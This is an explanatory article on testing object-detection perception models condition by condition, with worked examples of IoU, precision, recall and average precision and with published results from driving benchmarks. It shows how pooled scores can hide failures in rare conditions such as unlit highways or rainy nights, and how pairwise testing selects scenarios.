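# Testing perception models scenario by scenario: how one average score hides failures in rare conditions

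## What a perception test measures

A perception model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that turns readings from cameras, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) or other sensors into a description of the surroundings. Automated cars use these models to find other road users, and hospitals use related models to find disease in scans. Developers usually test a model on labelled examples and compute one average score, but that average can stay high while the model fails in a condition that makes up little of the data. To find such failures, developers can test scenario by scenario, which means sorting the examples by condition, such as rain at night, and scoring each group separately.

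In driving, the model's output is typically a list of objects. For a camera image, each entry has a class ("car", "pedestrian"), a box around the object and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A model that works in three dimensions also estimates how far away the object is, which way it faces and often how fast it moves. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts the errors in such a list into errors of existence (the model misses a road user or reports one that is not there), of classification (a pedestrian appears as a cyclist) and of state (a car's speed comes out too low). The standard detection scores mostly count existence errors. They also count a wrong class, because a "cyclist" box cannot match a pedestrian, but they count errors of state only when those errors put the box in the wrong place.

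Scoring the list requires examples with known answers. Human annotators mark every car and pedestrian in a set of recordings with a box, and these boxes, called the "ground truth", stand in for the real objects. Developers use some of this labelled data to train the model and some to tune it by choosing between versions and settings. They use the held-out test set only to measure the finished model. Without it, they can't tell whether the model has learned to find pedestrians or only memorized the pictures used in development. Hoss and colleagues report that an industry white paper, *Safety First for Automated Driving*, requires test data to be separate from development data.

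The easiest way to make a held-out set is to shuffle the recordings and set a share of them aside, which copies their mix of conditions. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Rain accounts for 19.4% of its annotated frames and night for 11.6%, and the training, validation and test sets all follow the same distribution. A thousand frames picked independently at random from this dataset would include about 116 night frames, and 95% of such samples would have between roughly 96 and 136. If rain were as common at night as by day, about 23 of the thousand frames would show rain at night.

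That mix may not match what cars encounter on the road. Caesar and colleagues hand-picked the nuScenes scenes for being interesting, such as those with busy intersections, construction sites, jaywalkers or occasional ambulances. A random split of nuScenes reproduces those choices as well as the weather during recording.

### Matching detections to objects

Before anyone can count hits and misses, a rule has to settle which detection belongs to which object. The usual criterion is overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the detected box and the annotated box share, divided by the area that the two cover together:

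IoU = area of intersection / area of union

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the model's detection is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The detection counts as a match if the threshold is 0.5, but a threshold of 0.75 makes it a false alarm and the pedestrian a miss. Benchmarks use different thresholds for different objects. Waymo's *2D Detection* challenge requires an IoU of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians, cyclists and signs.

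Overlap is a poor criterion for small objects in three dimensions. Seen from above, a pedestrian is perhaps 0.6 metres wide, so a box that lands 0.7 metres to one side has an IoU of zero, the same as a box on the far side of the street. Caesar and colleagues therefore match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground plane, at thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The misplaced box fails the strictest threshold and passes the rest. Using centre distance also separates finding an object from getting its size and heading right. The 4-metre threshold is lenient, though. It is wider than most traffic lanes, so a box can count as a match even if it places a pedestrian on the pavement who is actually in the road.

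Several detections can land on the same object. *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit* (Padilla, Passos and colleagues, 2021) matches detections in order of confidence, pairing each with the remaining object it overlaps most. An extra box on an already matched object counts as a false alarm. COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 object categories, also matches each detection to at most one object, according to *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023).

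After matching, a detection paired with an object is a true positive, a detection without one is a false positive, and an object without a detection is a false negative. True negatives, places where the model correctly reported nothing, are not counted because an image has no definite number of them.

### Precision, recall and average precision

Two ratios follow from these counts:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

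recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of the model's detections that match a real object. Recall is the share of real objects that the model detected, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Either precision or recall is easy to get right if the other is ignored. Padilla and colleagues point out that a detector can find every object by putting boxes of every size at every pixel, and can avoid false detections by producing no boxes.

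Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Lowering it lets more detections through, so recall can only rise or stay the same, while precision can rise or fall depending on how many of the added detections are correct. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives the precision-recall curve, which is usually a zigzag. Average precision (AP) is the area under this curve after some smoothing.

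In this example, a few images contain four pedestrians, and the model outputs five detections. The table lists the detections from most to least confident, using a matching threshold of 0.5 IoU. Each row gives the precision and recall from accepting that detection and all those above it.

| Detection | Confidence | Best overlap | Outcome | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.87 with pedestrian 1 | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
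| B | 0.90 | none (a signpost) | false positive | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.57 with pedestrian 2 | true positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.78 with pedestrian 3 | true positive | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.60 with pedestrian 1, already matched | false positive | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The smoothing step is called interpolation. At each level of recall r, it replaces the precision by the best precision available at that recall or any higher one:

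interpolated precision(r) = maximum of precision(s) over all s ≥ r

At a recall of 0.50 the raw precision is 0.67. But anyone who lowers the threshold as far as detection D gets a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.75, better on both counts, so the interpolated value at 0.50 is 0.75. The curve then has three steps. It stands at 1.00 up to a recall of 0.25, at 0.75 from there to a recall of 0.75, and at zero beyond that, because no threshold brings back pedestrian 4. The area is

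AP = 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.50 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625

The signpost, detection B, lowers the AP substantially because the model ranked it above two real pedestrians. Without it, the AP would be 0.75. The duplicate, E, has no effect because it comes after the last correct detection. AP is higher when a model ranks its correct detections above its false alarms, but it doesn't describe performance at any single confidence threshold. A car that acts only on detections with a confidence above 0.7, for example, would have a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.50. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) shows that very different precision-recall curves can have the same AP.

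Software packages compute the area in different ways. The PASCAL VOC benchmark at first averaged the interpolated precision at 11 evenly spaced levels of recall, and later switched to the exact area. COCO averages it at 101 levels. For the five detections above, 11 levels give 0.614 and 101 levels give 0.629, while the exact area is 0.625. These differences are small, but a tester comparing two models should use the same code for both.

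The matching threshold matters much more. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 makes detection C, which has an overlap of 0.57, a false positive and lowers the AP to 0.375. In a similar example from Padilla and colleagues, with twelve detections and twelve cats, the same change in threshold lowers the AP from 89.58% to 50.97%, even though the boxes are the same.

COCO averages the AP over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In the pedestrian example, using exact areas, the AP is 0.625 at the two loosest thresholds, 0.375 at the next four, 0.25 at the next two, where only detection A still matches, and zero at the last two. The average is 0.325, so the same five boxes score 0.625 or 0.325 depending on the benchmark's rules.

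All of this concerns one class. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the APs over all classes and, in many benchmarks, over the matching thresholds too:

mAP = sum of AP over all classes and thresholds / (number of classes × number of thresholds)

The mAP in nuScenes is the mean of 40 APs, one for each combination of 10 classes and 4 distances. Caesar and colleagues also discard the noisy parts of each curve, where precision or recall is below 10%, and set a class's AP to zero if nothing remains. Benchmarks use these names differently. COCO's "AP" is already an average over classes, and Padilla and colleagues warn that some papers treat COCO's AP at a threshold of 0.5 as identical to PASCAL's mAP at the same threshold, although the two use different interpolation.

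### Operating scenarios, design domains and strata

None of these formulas includes a term for weather. To account for it, a tester has to specify the conditions in which the system must work and then divide the test set by those conditions.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is supposed to operate. A robotaxi company's ODD might be the mapped streets of one city and its ring highway, by day and by night, in dry weather or rain, but not in snow. An operating scenario is a combination of conditions within the ODD, such as highway, rain and darkness. A stratum is the labelled test data from one scenario. If 300 of the 20,000 frames in the company's held-out test set come from the highway on rainy nights, those 300 frames are the stratum for that scenario.

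Engineers also use "scenario" in a narrower sense. Hoss and colleagues use the word for a sequence of scenes over time, such as one car cutting in ahead of another. An operating scenario is broader and covers, for example, all highway driving on rainy nights, regardless of what other vehicles do.

The same division works in medical imaging. A model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might be intended for adult hospital patients and for images from both fixed and portable machines. Its makers would call this the "intended use", and it serves as the ODD. X-rays taken at the bedside in intensive care, with a portable machine and the patient lying down, belong to one operating scenario, and all such images in the test set form its stratum. A model like this often gives one score for the whole image and no box, so there is no matching step, and precision and recall are calculated from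 counts of images or patients instead of objects. Doctors call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value".

### Rare classes, rare conditions and out-of-distribution conditions

People who worry about "rare cases" in perception often mean different problems, and a test that exposes one problem can be useless for finding another.

A rare class is a kind of object that seldom appears. The rarest in nuScenes is the ambulance, with about one annotation for every 10,000 of the most common class. Caesar and colleagues merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which cut 23 classes to the 10 in the detection task. Ambulances are not among the 10, so the score doesn't measure whether a model recognises them. When a rare class does stay in the test, it counts as much toward mAP as any other class. Oksuz and colleagues mention the toaster, which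 has nine instances in COCO's 2017 validation set. Its AP has a weight of one eightieth in the mAP, the same as the AP for people, though an AP based on nine toasters is unreliable.

A rare condition can involve ordinary objects in unusual circumstances, such as cars and pedestrians on a wet road at night. The mAP averages over object classes, so it has no separate term for such a condition. Cars that the model misses on rainy nights are counted in the same AP as cars on dry afternoons, and the average can hide the model's poor results on rainy nights.

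A condition is out-of-distribution when the training data did not cover it, regardless of how often it occurs on the road. The weather in nuScenes is sun, cloud and rain, so snow would be out-of-distribution for a model trained only on nuScenes, even in northern Norway, where snow is an everyday condition for half the year. Rain at night can be rare on the road but well covered in training if the developers collected enough of it. A dataset may also have plenty of rain and plenty of darkness but hardly any frames with both. Caesar and colleagues say researchers still need to study how well detectors carry over to other countries, driving on the other side of the road, unfamiliar road markings and vegetation, and object types absent from the training data.

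A random split will normally put some frames from a rare condition in the test set, where they can be examined, though there may be too few of them. It cannot include a condition that is missing from the recordings, because the training and test data both come from those recordings. If the recordings contain no snow, somebody has to drive in snow and label the new footage to find out how the model does there.

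## How one average hides a failure in a rare condition

Recall is the easiest score to trace from one condition to the total. The recall of a mixed test set is exactly the average of the strata's recalls, with each stratum counting in proportion to its objects:

pooled recall = sum over strata of (share of objects × recall)

If recall changes in one condition and stays the same everywhere else, then

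change in pooled recall = share of objects × change in recall in that condition

Suppose a test set has 10,000 objects, of which 160 (1.6%) appear on rainy nights. The current model finds 90% of objects in every condition. A new version still finds 90% in other conditions but only 40% on rainy nights, where it misses 96 objects instead of 16. Pooled recall falls by 0.016 × 0.50 = 0.008, from 0.900 to 0.892. If the new version found nothing on rainy nights, its pooled recall would still be 0.886.

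A loss of 0.8 points is easy to overlook, and a small gain elsewhere can cancel it. If the new version also raised recall outside rainy nights from 0.900 to 0.909, its pooled recall would be 0.901. A team that compares versions only by pooled recall would then replace a model that misses 10% of the objects on rainy nights with one that misses 60%.

The relevant share is the share of objects, which can be smaller than the share of frames because roads are emptier at night. For *DrivIng*, Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026) recorded the same 18-kilometre route in Germany by day, at dusk and at night. Night accounts for 31% of their frames but 23% of their labelled objects. Similarly, if 2.3% of a test set's frames show rain at night, and each has 30% fewer objects than the other frames, rainy nights hold 1.6% of the objects.

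Some datasets contain no examples of a condition, so an average score on them gives it no weight. Pham, Sevestre and colleagues (2019) report in *A\*3D Dataset* that 30% of their frames were recorded at night, compared with none in KITTI, an early and widely used driving benchmark from Karlsruhe. KITTI has no fog either. Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, trained a camera detector on KITTI and got an mAP of 77.5 on its clear images. When they added computer-generated fog to those images, the mAP fell to 34.2. The fog is artificial, so 34.2 is only a rough guide to performance in real fog, but the score of 77.5 could not reflect any failure in fog because the clear images contained none.

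### Pooled average precision is not an average of the strata

AP doesn't divide up as neatly as recall. The effect is easiest to see in the version of AP without interpolation, which *scikit-learn*, a common software library, computes. *The 2021 RecSys Challenge Dataset* (2021), which documents a contest for recommender systems, quotes the library's definition: a mean of the precisions at each threshold, weighted by the increase in recall since the previous threshold. Each correct detection raises recall by one object's worth, so for N objects this comes to

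AP = (1/N) × sum of the precision at each correct detection

An object that the model never finds adds nothing to the sum but still counts in N.

Suppose a test set has eight cars by day and two at night. By day, the model finds all eight cars with high confidence and raises no false alarms, so day AP is 1.00. At night, it raises one false alarm, finds one car with lower confidence than the false alarm, and misses the other car. Precision is 1/2 at the car it finds, so night AP is (1/2)/2 = 0.25. Weighting the two APs by their numbers of cars gives 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85.

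The pooled ranking starts with the eight day cars, followed by the night false alarm and the night car. Precision is 1 at each of the first eight cars and 9/10 at the ninth, so

pooled AP = (8 × 1 + 0.9) / 10 = 0.89

This is higher than the weighted mean because precision at the night car now includes the eight correct detections from the day, which raise it from one half among the night detections alone to nine out of ten in the pooled list.

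The pooled score can also fall below the weighted mean. Suppose the model raises two false alarms at night instead of one and is more confident in them than in any real car. Daytime performance is still perfect, and night AP drops to (1/3)/2 = 0.17. In the pooled ranking, though, both false alarms now come before every day car. Precision is 1/3 at the first day car and 2/4 at the second, rising to 8/10 at the eighth and 9/11 at the night car. These nine precisions add up to 5.96, and dividing by the ten cars gives a pooled AP of 0.60.

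| Position of the night false alarms | Day AP | Night AP | Mean weighted by objects | Pooled AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, below all day cars | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Two, above all day cars | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Interpolation does not change the first row. In the second row, it raises the pooled AP to 0.74, which is still below the weighted mean.

Both results follow from how precision combines across strata. At any one confidence threshold, pooled precision is the average of the strata's precisions weighted by their *detections*, while pooled recall is weighted by their *objects*. A model that assigns low confidence at night produces few night detections above a high threshold, so night has almost no influence on precision at the top of the ranking. If the model assigns high confidence to false alarms at night, they lower the precision at every rank below them, including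 the ranks of correct detections at noon.

This also affects which improvements look worthwhile. In the first row of the table, moving the night car above the night false alarm doubles night AP, from 0.25 to 0.50, but raises pooled AP only from 0.89 to 0.90. The same swap at the top of the ranking would raise pooled AP by 0.05. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves a related result for binary classifiers. If positives are much more common in one group than in another, a developer who maximises the area under a pooled precision-recall curve will tend to improve the ranking within the group that has more positives. The paper advises against this metric where fairness between groups matters. The theorem does not transfer directly to detection, which has no countable negatives, but the swap shows the same tendency.

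The organisers of the recommender contest wanted good results for obscure accounts as well as famous ones. They split post authors into five groups by number of followers, computed AP in each group and averaged the five scores. An entry that did well only on popular authors therefore scored lower than one that did well in every group.

### Twenty-five scenarios and three detectors

Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, applied the same idea to driving. They drove a car with five cameras on four kinds of route (campus, highway, residential and rural) in six conditions: fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light. These 24 combinations, plus a campus drive in good light, make 25 scenarios. From each scenario they picked 30 frames, six per camera, and labelled cars, people, traffic lights and five other classes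 by hand. The test set has 750 frames and 3,169 objects.

Highway frames make up just under 10% of the 156,345 frames the team chose from, so a random sample of 750 would include about 73 of them, compared with 180 in the balanced set. If the six conditions were equally common, the random sample would have roughly 12 highway frames for each.

The team tested three detectors. YOLOv8 is a fast convolutional network that can run in a car, Co-DETR is a large transformer, and SAM3 is a general-purpose model that looks for whatever a text prompt describes. None had been trained on this dataset. The table shows mAP, calculated by COCO's rules, for some of the scenarios. The mean and standard deviation cover 24 scenarios and leave out the campus drive in good light.

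| Scenario | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, no light | 12.9 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| Highway, fog | 16.8 | 42.8 | 55.7 |
| Rural, fog | 53.1 | 78.1 | 73.1 |
| Rural, no light | 28.2 | 29.0 | 53.7 |
| Rural, rain | 44.3 | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| Campus, low light | 32.6 | 54.1 | 46.1 |
| Equal-weight mean | 34.2 | 53.2 | 56.1 |
| Standard deviation | 10.7 | 14.3 | 11.0 |

The unlit highway is the worst scenario for all three detectors, and each scores less than half its mean there. Gohari and colleagues attribute this to motion blur at high speed combined with a lack of contrast, though they did not test the two separately. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on stop signs, mostly in simulation. They also found that poor light hurt detection most, with fog and a low sun the worst conditions.

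These equal-weight means count a rare scenario as much as a common one, but they still hide the failure on the unlit highway. An average for a single condition can hide a failure too. YOLOv8 averages 33.2 over the four fog scenarios, close to its overall mean of 34.2, so a report that listed only "fog" would show nothing unusual. But that average includes 53.1 on rural roads, its best result in any scenario, and 16.8 on the highway. The type of road may not explain the whole gap, because the thirty frames of highway fog and thirty of rural fog also differ in traffic and object distance, and perhaps in fog thickness.

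The standard deviation is an awkward summary of this variation. YOLOv8 has the smallest standard deviation of the three models, which Gohari and colleagues attribute to its consistently low scores. But its standard deviation is the largest as a share of the mean, at 31%, compared with 27% for Co-DETR and 20% for SAM3.

SAM3 has the highest mean, but Co-DETR beats it in 12 of the 24 scenarios. Co-DETR is better in rain on three of the four routes and in snow on three, while SAM3 is better without light on all four. SAM3 averages 45.0 in the unlit scenarios and Co-DETR 30.9, and this gap accounts for most of SAM3's overall lead. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, Co-DETR scores higher, with 65.9 to SAM3's 56.4. The choice between them depends on how much the car will drive in the dark, so changing the weights given to the scenarios can change which model scores highest.

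Some of these reversals are too small to rely on. Each scenario has an average of 127 objects, most of them cars, so the AP for buses or bicycles may depend on only a few of them. The study gives no confidence intervals. SAM3's lead of 0.3 points in campus fog could easily disappear with another thirty frames, though its lead of 25 points on unlit rural roads is harder to attribute to chance. The team also discarded every detection with a confidence below 0.5, which cuts off the end of the precision-recall curve and lowers AP more for a detector that tends to report low confidence in the dark.

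SAM3 is too slow to run in a car, so the team used it to label the remaining frames automatically and retrained YOLOv8 on those labels. Its mean score rose by 16.0 points, to 50.2. The gain was about twice as large in two scenarios where YOLOv8 had been weak, residential streets under direct sunlight (32.7 points) and highway fog (28.7 points).

### Cameras and lidar by day and at night

In an earlier comparison from 2021, Mirza and colleagues trained YOLOv3, a camera detector, and PointPillars, a lidar detector, on mixed data from each of three datasets, then scored them separately by day and at night. The scores are mAPs over cars and pedestrians at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

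| Detector and dataset | Whole validation set | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (camera), A\*3D | 65.4 | 68.9 | 36.5 |
| YOLOv3 (camera), Waymo | 34.1 | 35.5 | 21.9 |
| YOLOv3 (camera), nuScenes | 63.7 | 66.8 | 41.7 |
| PointPillars (lidar), A\*3D | 60.7 | 60.4 | 61.6 |
| PointPillars (lidar), Waymo | 52.7 | 53.8 | 54.6 |
| PointPillars (lidar), nuScenes | 56.2 | 55.4 | 57.9 |

The camera detector, YOLOv3, lost between 13.6 and 32.4 points at night. The lidar detector, PointPillars, gained slightly on all three datasets, which is plausible because lidar provides its own light. Mirza and colleagues suggest that daylight adds noise to lidar measurements. YOLOv3 draws 2D boxes and PointPillars draws 3D boxes, so their changes from day to night can be compared but their scores can't.

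On A\*3D, the pooled camera score is 65.4, only 3.5 points below the day score, even though night makes up 26% of the validation frames. Averaging the day and night scores by their share of frames would give 60.4. To get 65.4, night would have to count for only about 11%. Night frames may have contained fewer objects, or the correct night detections may have ranked below the day's, as in the example with ten cars. The study doesn't give object counts for day and night, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

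These detectors are old, and newer results support the finding about cameras more clearly than the one about lidar. Rößle and colleagues tested PETR, a camera model, and CenterPoint, a lidar model, on their German route. PETR's mAP was 35.9 by day, 35.7 at dusk and 22.4 at night, and CenterPoint's was 79.3, 72.5 and 66.1. Both lost just over 13 points between day and night, but that was 38% of PETR's daytime score and 17% of CenterPoint's.

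Rößle and colleagues attribute the lidar model's decline to the evening recordings having fewer nearby objects. Training may also have contributed. Mirza and colleagues tested one model on both day and night data, whereas Rößle and colleagues trained a separate model for each time of day. Their night models had fewer examples to learn from, because the night recording has less than half as many labelled objects as the day recording. But PETR's poor result at night can't come from a lack of exposure to darkness, because that version had trained only on night data.

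In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) tested the same two models on highway roadworks, again training them separately for day and night. CenterPoint scored 0.76 by day and 0.78 at night, and PETR scored 0.37 and 0.33. But the day and night scores average over different classes, so the team warns against comparing them directly.

### Classes and distances

Averaging over object classes can hide a failure even when the test set contains only one condition. The night mAP of 36.5 for YOLOv3 on A\*3D is the mean of 53.4 for cars and 19.5 for pedestrians. A reader who saw only the night score would know that something was wrong, but not how poorly the detector performed on pedestrians.

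The results from the German route cover eight classes, and each class's AP counts for one eighth of the mAP. The APs of individual classes can therefore change a lot while the mAP stays steady.

| Class | PETR, day | PETR, dusk | CenterPoint, day | CenterPoint, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 48.8 | 42.5 | 90.8 | 89.2 |
| Truck | 40.1 | 52.2 | 79.9 | 68.2 |
| Bus | 28.3 | 18.7 | 58.6 | 52.3 |
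| Trailer | 10.6 | 17.8 | 64.6 | 22.0 |
| Bicycle | 27.1 | 28.3 | 88.1 | 82.5 |
| Motorcycle | 60.8 | 63.2 | 94.9 | 83.2 |
| Pedestrian | 27.8 | 16.3 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
| Barrier | 43.9 | 46.6 | 77.7 | 60.3 |
| mAP | 35.9 | 35.7 | 79.3 | 66.1 |

PETR's mAP barely changed between day and dusk because improvements for trucks and trailers offset a drop of 11.5 points, or about two fifths, in its AP for pedestrians. CenterPoint detected cars nearly as well at night as by day, but its AP for trailers fell by 42.6 points, or two thirds, which takes 5.3 points off the mAP. The exact size of the trailer drop is uncertain because the dataset contains only 261 separate trailers across all three recordings.

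Averaging dilutes a failure in a rare condition twice, first across the conditions within a class and then across classes. If night held 10% of the trailers in a mixed test set, and pooled AP behaved roughly like a weighted mean, a 42.6-point drop in AP for trailers at night would lower the trailer AP by 4.3 points and the mAP by 0.5.

An average score can't show failures on a class it leaves out. The daytime roadworks data cover seven classes after the team merged similar ones. The night data contain no buses or motorcycles and only 39 pedestrian boxes, from two people. Xie and colleagues dropped these three classes from the night score because an AP from so few examples would be unreliable. That was reasonable, but CenterPoint's night mAP of 0.78 therefore covers only cars, trucks, trailers and barriers, and doesn't measure whether the model would detect a road worker on foot.

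Composite scores can also hide a failure. The nuScenes detection score combines mAP with the accuracy of the matched boxes' position, size and heading. At night in the roadworks, PETR's mAP fell from 0.37 to 0.33, but its detection score rose from 43.5 to 44.0 because the matched boxes had more accurate sizes and headings. The different classes may also account for some of this.

An average can hide failures at long distance much as it hides failures in bad weather. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one camera detector and one lidar detector over the nuScenes validation set and recorded which of its 187,544 objects each found. Overall, 31.2% of the objects were missed by both detectors. That share was 5.2% within 10 metres of the car and 58.3% beyond 50 metres. By class, it ranged from 23.0% for cars to 46.0% for bicycles.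 Part of the difference between classes may come from the matching rule, which required an overlap of 0.3 as seen from above and is harder to meet for narrow objects.

Even a test designed to measure robustness can produce an average that hides a model's weakness in one condition. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, argue that mAP does not capture how well a model copes with bad weather. They added seven artificial effects, including fog, rain and darkness, to 100 images and increased each one until the detector's output changed. Their main result for Faster R-CNN, an older detector, is that its output changed at 71.9% of full intensity, averaged over all seven effects. A model could reach that average and still fail early in fog.

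### What a pooled score measures

Pooled recall estimates the chance that the model will find an object picked at random from the test set's mix of conditions. If that mix matches the road, pooled recall predicts the total number of misses correctly. In the example at the start of this section, that total rises only from 1,000 missed objects to 1,080. An operator needs pooled recall to estimate how many objects a fleet will miss in a year. But it is a poor measure of the risk to a pedestrian on a rainy night, when the model misses 60% of objects.

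*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) describes frameworks for assuring the safety of automated driving. They organise the evidence by which scenarios a test covered, how dangerous those scenarios are and how often they occur, because a single average is not enough.

Pooled AP is calculated from a single confidence ranking of detections from all conditions, so it can reveal problems that separate scores for each condition miss. Suppose a model detects two cars by day with confidences of 0.95 and 0.94 and raises two false alarms at 0.80. At night it detects both cars with confidences of only 0.60 and 0.55 and raises no false alarms. AP is 1.00 in each condition because the real cars rank above any false alarms. In the pooled ranking, the daytime false alarms rank above the night cars, and AP falls to 0.82. A system with one fixed confidence threshold would have to accept the false alarms by day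 or miss both cars at night.

Pooled AP can thus be lower than the AP in every stratum. Mirza and colleagues have such a case in their results for AVOD, a detector that combines camera and lidar. On A\*3D, its AP for pedestrians is 38.5 by day, 39.3 at night and 33.1 over the whole validation set, which consists of exactly those day and night frames. They don't comment on the discrepancy. It could be due to an error in the table or a difference in confidence between day and night. A tester who finds such a gap should compare the confidence scores in the two conditions before choosing a threshold.

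## Choosing the scenarios to test

A tester has to choose the strata before scoring a model on each one. The ODD of the robotaxi company described earlier covers an endless variety of situations, so the tester has to reduce it to a list short enough that somebody can collect and label data for every entry.

### Attributes of a driving domain

Testers can start from a published taxonomy. For automated vehicles, ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2023) sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery elements are features that stay in place, such as lanes, signs, road surfaces, junctions and temporary structures. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particles in the air, illumination and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself.

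The six-layer model, a common alternative, has separate layers for the road network, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the environment and digital information. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) uses six layers to compare urban datasets and notes that some parts of an ODD are harder to read from existing recordings than others. Testers may therefore be unable to sort old footage by some of the attributes they list.

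Standards differ in how they treat the state of the sensors. ISO 34503 covers conditions inside the vehicle only in an annex. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard on hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, counts sensing capability as part of the operational design domain (ODD) and mentions a sensor blocked by ice. A perception test needs to include the state of the sensors because water on the lens can blur an image as badly as water in the air.

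For the robotaxi company, a first list might have six attributes with four values each.

| Attribute | Values | Nearest place in ISO 34503 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | none, light, moderate, heavy | Environmental conditions |
| Light | day, dusk, night with street lighting, unlit night | Environmental conditions |
| Road | ring highway, main road, side street, junction | Scenery elements |
| Object distance | under 30 m, 30–60 m, 60–90 m, over 90 m | Dynamic elements |
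| Object visibility | full, slightly hidden, half hidden, mostly hidden | Dynamic elements |
| Camera lens | clean, droplets, dirt, condensation | Annex on the vehicle |

Distance and visibility describe individual objects, so one frame can contribute to several strata. For example, it can show one pedestrian at 20 metres and another at 70. A test driver therefore has to plan only for the other four attributes.

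Some attributes have to be translated into properties of the model's input before they can be tested. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), a paper on aviation, starts from a requirement that a system work from −5°C to 40°C, in mist or in full sun. A camera image doesn't record temperature, so the engineers have to restate the weather as ranges of brightness and contrast, and justify the translation.

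The list should also include some conditions just outside the ODD. ISO 34503 distinguishes the conditions a system is designed for from those it will encounter where it operates, and calls for tests both inside and outside the ODD. The robotaxi company excludes snow from its ODD, but rain can turn to sleet during a trip on a cold evening.

### Covering pairs of conditions

Six attributes with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Gohari and colleagues used 30 frames for each of their scenarios. With that many frames per combination, the test set would need 122,880 labelled frames.

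Software engineers have the same problem with programs that have many settings, and one of their answers is pairwise testing. It requires every value of each attribute to occur together with every value of every other attribute in at least one test condition. Six attributes form 15 pairs, and each pair of attributes has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 240 value pairs to cover. A single test condition, such as heavy rain on an unlit highway with droplets on the lens and a half-hidden car at 70 metres, covers 15 of them. The minimum is therefore

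240 / 15 = 16 test conditions

Six attributes can't be covered with this minimum of 16 conditions. Every pair of values from two attributes would have to occur exactly once, so each value would occur in four conditions and no two conditions could share more than one value. Any given condition would then share its rainfall with three others, its light with three different ones, and so on for all six attributes. That requires 18 other conditions, but only 15 exist. With five attributes the count is exactly 15, and a set of 16 is possible. The test driver has to plan for four attributes and therefore needs 16 recording conditions instead of 256.

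A smaller example shows what pairwise coverage leaves out. These four conditions cover every pair of values for three attributes with two values each:

| Condition | Road surface | Light | Oncoming headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | no |
| 2 | dry | night | yes |
| 3 | wet | day | yes |
| 4 | wet | night | no |

Suppose the detector misses pedestrians when headlights reflect off a wet road at night. The failure occurs only when all three values are present, and none of the four conditions combines them, so the model passes every test.

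This gap grows with the number of attributes. The robotaxi company's six attributes form 20 groups of three, and each group has 64 combinations of values, which makes 1,280 triples. One test condition covers 20 triples, so a pairwise set of 20 conditions covers at most 400, less than a third of the total. Covering every triple takes at least 64 conditions.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. This gives only limited support for pairwise testing, because the figure includes combinations of three and four inputs. It also comes from conventional programs, where a fault is often in one branch of the code, whereas a neural network can get gradually worse as more conditions are combined. The paper recommends adding random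 samples to catch failures that need more conditions than the test set combines.

### Pairwise coverage of vision datasets

*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to a scene in which a child crosses the road in front of an approaching car. The paper described the scene with ten attributes, including time of day, haze, street condition and the child's contrast with the background, which gave 11,520 combinations. It excluded 2,304 of these with the rule that a wet or icy street always has reflections. PICT, a free program, then covered every pair of attribute values in the remaining 9,216 combinations with 21 test conditions, and every triple with 73.

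Random choice did worse. Twenty-one random combinations missed about 28 of the 321 possible pairs, 50 missed about 3, and it took 100 to cover nearly all of them. The same number of combinations from real driving would probably cover fewer pairs, because the simulation drew every value equally often and a car on the road seldom meets ice or fog.

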